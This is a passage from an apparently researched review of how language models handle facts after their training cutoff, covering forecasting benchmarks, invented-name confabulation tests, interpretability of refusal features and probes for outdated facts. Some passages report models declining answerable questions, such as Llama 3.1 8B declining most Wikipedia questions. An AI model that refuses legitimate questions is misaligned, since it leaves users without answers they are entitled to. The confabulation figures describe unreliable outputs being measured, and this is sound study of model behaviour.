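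The last two columns probably make four of the models look worse than they were. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". If a model answers "no" and writes 90, meaning it is 90% sure of "no", the scoring treats this as a 90% forecast of "yes". If the event doesn't happen, the model gets a penalty of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

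Three other models apparently made the same mistake some of the time. DeepSeek answered "no" 204 times but gave only 42 numbers below 50. The counts were 211 and 70 for Kimi, and 228 and 117 for Qwen. Only Claude's counts roughly match, at 191 and 177. Claude's Brier score of 0.227 is slightly better than the 0.24 that a constant forecast of 40% would have scored.

Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, based largely on GPT-5.2, which reasoned the longest and had the highest ECE. The confusion about the scale more likely explains that score. The two confidence columns avoid this problem because they count both a 90 and a 10 as 90% confidence in the answer the model chose. In those columns, GPT-5.2 is not the worst of the five.

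KalshiBench has no questions from before the cutoffs, so it can't show whether models are more overconfident about the future than about equally hard questions on the past. The hard-easy effect alone could produce some overconfidence when accuracy is only 64 to 69%.

### Scientific results from before and after the cutoff

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific results that first appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. Some came out before a given model's cutoff and some after, so the same model can be scored on both groups.

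One paper from October 2025, for example, describes a thin film that blocks electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre. A yes-or-no question asks whether a method will achieve this by October 2025. An altered version changes the figure to about 75 decibels, so the correct answer is "no". For most results, another question asks which of four technical approaches is most likely to succeed. Other questions ask for the month in which the result will appear.

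This table shows accuracy before and after each model's cutoff for the four models with results for both periods. The yes-or-no column averages the original and altered versions.

| | Cutoff | Yes or no (guessing: 50%) | Choice of approach (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 50.3% → 49.1% | 83.0% → 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 49.5% → 52.6% | 76.2% → 69.9% |
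| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.8% → 48.0% | 61.9% → 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | June 2024 | 47.6% → 52.6% | 49.7% → 46.6% |

Accuracy on the choice of approach fell by 3 to 6 points after the cutoff in all four models. On the yes-or-no questions, the models did no better than guessing either before or after the cutoff.

Wu and colleagues compared calibration on the two sides for three models, using a random 500 of the results. These are the ECEs before and after the cutoff when the models had no web search:

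| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of approach | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.252 → 0.332 |
| Yes or no, original | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.215 → 0.221 |
| Yes or no, altered | 0.338 → 0.211 | 0.187 → 0.193 | 0.497 → 0.564 |
| Month of publication | 0.321 → 0.339 | 0.311 → 0.251 | 0.497 → 0.278 |

Calibration error was higher after the cutoff in eight of the twelve comparisons, though by less than 0.01 in three of those, and lower in the other four. So not every kind of forecast is less calibrated for events after the cutoff.

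The choice of approach is the easiest row to interpret. DeepSeek's accuracy in this sample fell from 67% to 57% after the cutoff, while its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% to 90%. One would expect this if a model doesn't detect that it has passed its knowledge cutoff. Claude's confidence also barely changed, from about 72% to 71%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 72%. Because Claude had been underconfident before the cutoff, this improved its calibration. GPT-5.4's confidence fell by about as much as its accuracy, from 85% to 82%.

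These samples are small. GPT-5.4 had only about 100 questions of this kind from after its cutoff, so a change of three points could easily be chance. DeepSeek's 10-point drop in accuracy probably overstates the decline, since its accuracy fell by only 3 points on the full set. If its confidence also stayed flat on the full set, its overconfidence grew by about 3 points rather than 9.

The yes-or-no rows are weaker evidence about the cutoff. The correct answer is "yes" for every original question and "no" for every altered one, so the ECE in each row depends heavily on which answer a model tends to give. Claude answered "yes" to only 27% of the original questions, which made it badly overconfident on them and much less so on the altered ones. GPT-5.4 tended to answer "yes" and showed the opposite pattern.

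The results for dates are also hard to interpret, because their ECE compares confidence with a partial score. An answer *d* months off scores exp(−0.1*d*), or 0.55 for a six-month error. All the models tended to guess dates that were too late, and their guesses clustered around a few dates. Wu and colleagues note that this clustering can make guesses about post-cutoff results look more accurate. That may be why DeepSeek's average score for dates rose from 0.16 to 0.35.

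Models differ from each other much more than they differ across the cutoff. On the full set of approach questions, GPT-5.4 was 85% confident and 82% right, and Claude was 72% confident and 72% right. The other four models tested were 82 to 91% confident and only 43 to 59% right. On the yes-or-no questions, all six were overconfident, with average confidence of 56 to 76% and accuracy of 45 to 52%.

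The questions about older results are also worded as forecasts and leave out the names of new methods. For explaining confident outdated answers, this limit matters more than sample size. The models often didn't recall the older results, even though those results predated the cutoff. With unrestricted web search, GPT-5.4's accuracy on older approach questions rose from 85% to 97%, and its score for dates rose from 0.28 to 0.75. The study therefore mostly compares one set of forecasts with another. The cutoff makes a modest difference when both sets of questions look like predictions, but the study can't show what happens when a question looks like recall.

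Search could also make confidence less accurate. On altered questions about results from after the cutoff, unrestricted search raised GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.211 to 0.527. Evidence that nearly fits a question can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. One altered question asked whether a method would show that interactions between metal atoms dominate in particles smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found a paper with the general finding and answered "yes", although the paper's abstract didn't mention that size limit.

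### Revising a forecast

Even relevant news helps only if the model changes its forecast by a suitable amount. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) uses a benchmark called EvolveCast to test whether models do this. The benchmark has 1,613 test cases, made by pairing news items with 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community forecast.

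In the prompt, Yuan and colleagues first gave a model the date on which the question opened and asked for a forecast. They then gave it a later date and a news headline and asked again. They checked whether the model's forecast rose, fell or stayed about the same, and whether the community forecast did the same over that period.

The stated forecasts of six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, moved in the same direction as the community's in 22 to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three directions at random would match 33% of the time.

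The models did better when asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. The best, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reasoning training, matched the community about 49% of the time, compared with 34% when it gave two separate probabilities. It could therefore infer more from the headline than it expressed in those probabilities. The two larger reasoning models did slightly worse when given all the news so far instead of only the latest item.

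Yuan and colleagues describe the updates as inconsistent or too conservative. However, the models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could only move in steps of about ten percentage points, while a community forecast can move by one or two. The human forecasters had also probably seen more than the one headline. Models this small may not handle news the way the largest ones do.

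*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four chatbots use what they learn about a task's difficulty by attempting it. The tasks included predicting American football games and Academy Award winners, answering trivia and identifying sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after attempting the tasks. Both tended to overestimate beforehand, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study (Bittel, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*).

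Afterwards, people adjusted their estimates. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 correct answers, gets 15, and then estimates 16. The chatbots didn't adjust and, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

That result comes from sketches, though, and the results for football predictions were different. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an early report on the project, found that ChatGPT's average confidence about the games matched its accuracy. Bard (now Gemini) was marginally overconfident, and people were slightly underconfident. In all three groups, confidence was a poor guide to which individual predictions would be right.

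### Bots that match professional forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems now do far better than these studies might suggest. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which developers' bots forecast real events and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. This difference is a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935).

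| | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate benchmark and concludes that AI has likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

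Developers build the bots in these tournaments by writing a program around one or more language models. The program typically searches for recent news, asks for several forecasts, and combines them. After a 2025 tournament, Metaculus listed combining forecasts among the best practices, along with reading a bot's reasoning on past questions to improve its prompts. Metaculus' later *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that when everyone uses a leading model, the choices developers make in the surrounding program matter much more.

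The tie was also the result of ten bots together, which adds a second round of combining. Combining bots works only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament lost to the professionals by 12 points per question.

Some simpler bots pair one model with a news search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses, follows several of them through the Metaculus Cup, a tournament also open to the public. In spring 2026, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, but many of them answered few questions. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters. The bot was therefore a respectable forecaster, but not close to the best.

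Metaculus scores the probabilities themselves, so a badly overconfident bot would lose many points. The summer result is good evidence that systems built from language models can express uncertainty about events after their cutoffs. It is much weaker evidence about a single model answering from memory. A bot that has just read this week's news can find out whether Lind is still in charge without knowing how often company heads leave. FutureEval's questions also make clear that the bot is forecasting, so it doesn't have to notice that an old answer may be out of date.

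## Experiments with unknown and invented names

Unlike a forecasting question, a question about a new product or a newly elected politician doesn't make it obvious that the answer is a prediction. Often the only clue that it concerns something after the training cutoff is a name that wasn't in the training data. Real new names are hard to use for testing whether models respond to this clue, because some of them may have been in the training data.

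Researchers can use invented names to test how a model answers questions about things its training data doesn't describe. Because these things don't exist, every specific answer about them is a confabulation, so researchers can invent as many names as they need without writing an answer key.

A model has little basis for telling an invented name from one coined after its cutoff, since neither occurs in its training data. Confabulation rates on invented names should therefore carry over to new names of a similar style. Success rates may not carry over, because HalluLens and PhantomBench, the two benchmarks described here, also count a flat denial that the thing exists as a success. The same reply about a real new product would be a mistaken premise denial.

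### Blended species and imaginary bookstores

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a task called NonExistentRefusal in *HalluLens*. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing words from real ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked that none appeared in a database of species or a list of 250,000 drugs. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, including a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Models often recognize names they invented themselves as fictional, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. A web search then confirmed that nothing with those names existed.

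The prompts simply asked for information about the thing, and a model failed if its response treated the thing as real. These are the results for six of the 13 models:

| | Accepted a blended species or drug name | Accepted an invented business, event or product | Declined a question that Wikipedia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
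| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

The last column comes from a separate HalluLens task, with questions about Wikipedia pages the models had probably seen in training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it also declined most of the questions it had a chance of answering. General caution doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Claude 3 Sonnet declined as many answerable questions as Llama 3.1 405B and still accepted five times as many blended names.

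All 13 models did worse on the blended names than on the invented businesses, events and products. An unfamiliar Latin name looks like thousands of real but obscure ones, which may make its absence from the training data harder to notice. Some of the failures were milder than the scores indicate, because Claude models often accepted a made-up species but added that they were confident of very little about it.

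### Questions that presume the thing exists

*PhantomBench* uses 62,411 invented names and 23 models. Its program for technical terms splits real words and joins the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then puts the new word into a real term to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events, places and creative works, *PhantomBench* joins a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner".

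The program discards any name that occurs in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. This removed 28% of the candidates, so plausible combinations of real words are often already names of real things. Dolma ends in 2023, and a later web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of the remaining names as existing. Leaving out the flagged names barely changed the results.

Each name appeared in several questions. Some asked whether the thing exists, and others presumed it does by asking what it means, when it began or where it happened. Six widely used open models answered the full set. On average, they affirmed that the thing exists 16% of the time, but they gave a made-up date 22% of the time, a made-up place 29% and a made-up meaning 33%. Gemma 3 12B gave made-up meanings 86.7% of the time on average, the highest rate for any model on any kind of question. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest average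 on meanings, at 11%.

So models often fail to use doubts that they express when asked directly. One exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which affirmed the existence of 14% of a sample of invented terms but gave a date for only 1% of them. A model could also answer "no" to an existence question without recognizing anything, because "no" is an easy, safe answer.

On smaller samples, *PhantomBench* compared more kinds of model. The figures are the shares of responses that treated the invented thing as real:

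| | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Events, places and works: does it exist? | Events, places and works: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% | 8% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 10% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 9% | 31% |
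| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 15% | 67% |

The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, recognized most invented names when asked whether they existed, and then explained more than half of them when asked what they meant. Giving GPT-OSS more room to reason lowered its rates, but many of its longer attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer, and the rates exclude those attempts.

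Model size had no consistent effect. Qwen 3 models mostly improved up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version was worse. Llama 3.3 70B confabulated far more meanings than Llama 3.1 8B. The version probably matters as well as the size, because in HalluLens, Llama 3.3 70B also accepted more blended names than Llama 3.1 70B (67% compared with 41%).

Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, treated 47% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90% for the original. BioMistral treated 76% as real, compared with 67% for the Mistral model it was built on. SaulLM, a legal model, treated 90% of invented legal terms as real, compared with 64% for its base model.

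In a manual check of 64 successful abstentions, 11 still contained false information about something related. For example, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision in Los Angeles that never took place.

### How well invented names stand in for rare ones

*PhantomBench* also tested rare real names (at most 15 occurrences in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the abstention rate on invented names correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare names, but only at 0.31 with the rate on common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names, tending to express uncertainty about the thing itself. With common names, they more often accepted that the thing exists but avoided the question, for example by replying that it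 has no single date.

This supports using invented names to predict how often a model will abstain on rare real ones. The comparison looked only at abstention, so it doesn't establish how accurate the model is when it answers. Human raters also found the invented events, places and works more generic than real rare ones.

Invented names should be similar to names from after a model's training cutoff, since the training data contains neither, but *PhantomBench* didn't compare the two. They probably differ mainly in style, since the names of new products and politicians often look familiar.

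### Which questions draw a made-up answer

The kind of fact also matters. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects. They used 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country. A model answered that the imaginary star Bolo-03459 is in the constellation Scorpius and that the imaginary Tedoso Hall is in the United States.

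Lu and colleagues suspected that models confabulate most when a relation is linear, meaning that one simple calculation leads from the hidden state of any subject to the hidden state of its answer:

$$\hat{o} = W s + b$$

Here *s* is the subject's hidden state, and *W* and *b* are a table and a list of numbers that stay the same for the whole relation. They fitted *W* and *b* on some real pairs, such as landmarks and their countries, and tested them on others. The linearity score is the average gain in similarity to the true answer's hidden state *o*:

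$$\Delta\cos = \mathrm{average}\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the subject's hidden state has a cosine of 0.03 with the answer's and the calculated hidden state has a cosine of 0.95 with it, the gain is 0.92. Landmark to country scored 0.94, star to constellation 0.92, and company to chief executive only 0.62.

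The proposed explanation is that a model can apply a linear calculation to any subject, including one it has never seen, and get a plausible country or constellation whether or not it has learned the fact. A company's chief executive can't be calculated this way, because the model must have stored that particular name. A missing name is therefore easier to detect, and the model is more likely to decline to answer.

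The results fit this explanation. The more linear a relation was, the more often all four models made up answers about it, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. On real subjects, wrong answers about linear relations were also more often of the right type. For instance, one model wrongly named Nike, a company that makes products, as the maker of a camera part.

Lu and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and didn't test the mechanism by changing anything inside the models. A simpler explanation is that there are few countries and constellations, so they are easy to guess. The statistical controls suggest that linearity also matters, but they don't fully separate the two explanations. If the pattern extends to real new names, a model should be more likely to decline to answer when asked who heads a newly founded company than when asked which country the company is in.

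### Features that mark a name as known or unknown

Models that decline questions about unfamiliar names must be computing something that separates those names from familiar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for this signal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's hidden states as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because it can use only a few at a time, each direction, or feature, often corresponds to something a person can recognize.

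The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7.

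Some features scored well on all four types of name. In one model, a feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while a feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The activity of these features had almost no correlation with how predictable each word was, so they don't just detect improbable text.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the hidden state *h* while the model processed a question:

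$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h + \alpha d$$

where *d* is the feature's direction and *α* sets the strength. Researchers call this steering. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature lowered refusals slightly. In one case, the model had declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, and after steering it made up an answer. Llama 3.1 8B also declined more with the unknown-name feature, but the known-name feature didn't reduce its refusals.

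The unknown-name feature seems to work partly by interfering with recall. Some parts of the model called attention heads normally carry facts from the name's position to the answer's position. Steering with this feature made these heads draw less on the name.

The autoencoders were trained on the version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text, yet their features changed refusals in the chat version. This suggests that next-word training had already produced the distinction between known and unknown names, and that post-training connected it to refusing.

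Ferrando and colleagues also ran the most relevant test for post-cutoff questions, on 283 songs released after August 2024, which they took as the models' cutoff:

| Share of new song titles | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The features responded in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature missed between a quarter and almost half of the new titles, so a new name doesn't reliably activate it. Other new names could be easier to detect, because song titles often reuse common phrases and the researchers acknowledge that some may overlap with the training data.

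### A default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed the process further in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They used 30 million features to build a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, and traced how those features raised or lowered one another on a given prompt. They then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

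Researchers prompted a model for the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. When the model only had to continue a sentence about him, it made up the answer "pickleball". In the usual chat format, its reply was an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him.

Tracing the apology led to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in almost any conversation between a person and an assistant switch these on, so declining appears to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. Other features pushed the model toward naming a sport, but they were too weak to change the response.

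When the prompt asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model answered "Basketball". His name activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Strengthening those features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".

The same circuit can cause wrong answers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-answer features, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined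 to name a paper by Karpathy too. Apparently, the familiarity of his name was enough to trigger an answer, whether or not the model could recall his papers.

Anthropic described the finding that the model declines by default as counter-intuitive. The evidence comes from a few hand-picked prompts in one model, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

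### Whether models use these features

The Gemma experiments also have the weakness of relying on large changes. The steering added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and a change that large might cause refusals through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with realistic values. They paired questions about known and unknown names, copied a feature's value from the unknown case into the known one, and measured how much of the natural difference in abstention came with it:

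$$\rho = \frac{\text{abstention after copying} - \text{abstention on known names}}{\text{abstention on unknown names} - \text{abstention on known names}}$$

Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones. If copying the value raises abstention on known names from 10% to 13%, *ρ* is 3/60, or 0.05. If the feature fully accounted for the behaviour, *ρ* would be 1.

Che and Li confirmed that the published features separate known from unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and that strong steering causes refusals. But copying the features' natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference in abstention. This isn't simply because the test is too insensitive, since the same kind of test detected an effect for a direction linked to refusing instructions.

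Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it in had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. In Gemma, removing it had a larger effect. Recognition of names therefore probably influences abstention, but not through a single mechanism that works the same way in every model. They cite another 2026 audit, of a Qwen model, in which steering a single feature didn't improve calibration.

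*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an autoencoder to break down into features the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. It found features for hedging, politeness and apology, but only one of them, which produces the opening word of a refusal, accounted for the direction's causal effect. It found no feature that marks a confabulation. This would make sense if a confabulation is what happens when nothing stops the model from answering, though the autoencoder could have missed such a feature.

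Nobody has repeated Che and Li's test on the Claude circuit. The evidence that models distinguish known from unknown names is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they use the distinction.

### Familiar names and new facts

All these experiments concern things the model has never learned about. Bang and colleagues even exclude outdated answers from their definition of hallucination. If a model with a 2023 cutoff is asked after the 2024 Paris Games who hosted the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, its answer is wrong but isn't a hallucination by their definition, because it matches the training data.

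If recognizing a name suppresses a model's tendency to decline, the model can decline questions about new names but should fail to decline ones about new events involving familiar people. The model knows the name "Mara Lind" well, so the name would suppress the tendency to decline whether or not she has resigned. The same applies to a question about when Adan Canto died. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which asked about events after the cutoff involving familiar people.

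The closest test uses errors about well-known subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago". This association can help a model recall facts about his career, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that he was born there. They sorted wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. If this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by an association with the subject.

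Inside Llama 3 8B, association-driven errors looked much like correct recall. Standard detectors separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. After being trained to refuse, the model refused in only 33% of association-driven error cases, compared with 82% of the others. Association-driven errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular.

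An outdated answer should be at least as hard to detect, because the model is correctly recalling something that used to be true. This is also an inference, since Cheang and colleagues didn't separate outdated answers from other errors, but it doesn't depend on the features that Che and Li questioned.

Familiar names don't always prevent a refusal. Many models declined to answer most of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about recent news, even though some involved long-famous people such as George Foreman. This is probably because many of the questions contain a recent date, so the inference applies best to questions without one, such as "Who runs the company?"

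A signal more specific than name recognition would prevent some errors. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B got at least one fact right and another wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 names, the kind of partly known case that Ferrando and colleagues mostly discarded. It also found directions in the hidden states that indicate whether the model can recall a particular fact. Such a signal might have prevented the Karpathy error, since the model couldn't recall which papers he had written. It would not prevent the outdated answer about Lind, because the model can still recall that she runs the company.

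## Signals of outdated facts inside the model

The experiments on names suggest that little stops a model from giving an answer it remembers well, even if the answer is out of date. The model might still contain some other sign that the fact could have changed, and researchers have looked for one in its confidence and hidden states.

### Confidence in outdated answers

Zhang and Choi measured how much less reliable a confidence threshold becomes as facts change. They set the threshold so that 55% of T5's answers above it were correct according to the 2018 answer key. Only 27% of the answers above the same threshold were correct according to the 2021 key. For a second system, which looked up passages in an old copy of Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 22%.

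Models tend to be less confident about facts that can change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested six models with about 7 billion parameters by having them complete statements covering 35 relations, such as a country's capital or a footballer's team. Llama 2 gave the first piece of its answer an average probability of 0.55 for facts with one permanent answer and 0.28 for changeable facts. But it was also much less accurate on the changeable facts, so it may simply have known less about them. In the chat version of the same model, the averages were closer, at 0.88 and 0.79.

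*Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and again found lower confidence on changeable facts. On a second dataset, however, all four models tested were slightly more confident about the changeable facts. That dataset infers changeability from Wikipedia edits, and more than half of its changeable facts had only one more edit than the static ones, so many of its labels are doubtful.

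*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) examined 400 questions, half of which had answers that could change over time. It found only mild correlations between a model's uncertainty and whether the answer could change (0.23 to 0.29 for two Gemma 2 models). The models judged this noticeably better when asked directly. They apparently contain some information about which facts expire, but their confidence reflects little of it.

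### Outdated answers and confabulations

The work above concerns kinds of fact, but Elbadry and colleagues tested whether a model contains a sign that a particular fact has changed. Their 1,342 facts came from Wikidata, a public database that records start and end dates, and covered who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They turned these into 3,511 questions about particular years from 2010 to 2026, using only years in which one holder kept the role throughout. The six chat models they tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

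Their labelling procedure marks a fact as changed if whoever held the role in the year of the question took over after the model's cutoff. (The paper's main text instead compares the holder at the cutoff with the holder in April 2026. The two rules disagree if the change came after the year of the question.) A program then compares the model's answer with the list of past and present holders. These are the wrong answers that Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave about changed facts:

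| Whom the answer names | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) | 190 |
| The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) | 165 |
| Nobody on the list | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) | 864 |

The first two kinds are outdated answers, and the paper calls the third confabulation. Confabulations were more common than outdated answers in all six models. Only 14 to 48% of the wrong answers named a former holder, perhaps because many of the roles are obscure and the models had never learned who held them.

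Some of the labels are probably wrong. An answer that matches nobody could be a nickname the program missed or a person missing from Wikidata, and the program accepts a surname alone as a match. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic labelling more generally. One person checked 900 answers for false statements, and a second person, who checked 300 of them, agreed well with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Every automatic method agreed with the first person substantially less. But checking a name against a list is easier than checking an answer for false statements.

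Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the first kind of answer in the table from the third, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The hidden states therefore seem to differ between remembered and invented names. The lowest figure, for Qwen 2.5, is also the least certain because that model gave only 18 outdated answers of the first kind. The experiment left out answers that name the holder at the cutoff, which is the mistake a model would make about Mara Lind.

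### Why existing detectors miss changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues next checked whether existing methods could tell changed facts from unchanged ones. They tried eight measures of the output, including word probabilities and semantic entropy, and three kinds of probe (SAPLMA, CCS and semantic entropy probes). Average AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The paper concludes that models represent change separately from correctness and uncertainty. But much of this failure has a simpler explanation. By the paper's counts, the models got only 8 to 24% of questions right even when the facts hadn't changed.

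Take Llama 2, which was right on 14% of them, and imagine a detector that knows for certain whether each answer is right. Assume that every answer about a changed fact is wrong. If one picks a changed fact and an unchanged fact at random, the detector ranks them correctly in the 14% of cases where the unchanged one got a right answer. In the other 86% it has two wrong answers and can only guess, so

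$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.14 + \frac{0.86}{2} = 0.57$$

The average over the six models, which isn't calculated in the paper, is 0.58. This figure is approximate because the paper's counts include earlier years that the comparison left out. Still, even a perfect detector of wrong answers would have scored about as badly as the methods tested. The low scores show that confidence doesn't identify changed facts in this dataset, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it separates outdated answers from correct ones.

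Elbadry and colleagues also report that, among answers naming someone who left before the cutoff, 31% looked more certain (had lower entropy) than the median correct answer. This would have been 50% if the models had been equally sure of outdated and correct answers, so they were somewhat less sure of the outdated ones overall. The paper gives no such figure for answers naming the holder at the cutoff. Those may well be more confident, since the name was still current when the training data ended.

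### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the first word of the model's answer to predict directly whether a fact had changed. Its AUROC averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.80 for Gemma 2 9B to 0.93 for Mistral 7B.

A probe could reach such a score through shortcuts, and the paper rules out several, including memorising facts. A probe trained on a question about Pennsylvania's governor in 2024 could recognise Pennsylvania in a question about 2025. To prevent this, the researchers kept all questions about the same fact together, in either the training set or the test set.

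A probe could also use the year in the question as a shortcut. A question about 2015 can't be about a holder who took over after 2022, so the year alone could give a probe most of the labels. AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98 with all years included. To limit the shortcut, the main results use only years after each model's cutoff year. The year is still a partial clue, because more roles have changed hands by 2026 than by 2023. But when the researchers removed the time words from the questions, the average AUROC over five models fell only from 0.919 to 0.881.

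The probe also worked on kinds of role absent from its training data. The researchers extended the dataset to 18 relations, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. AUROC averaged 0.821, compared with 0.882 when the probe had trained on other facts from every relation. A probe trained on only the original four relations still scored 0.785 on the 14 new ones.

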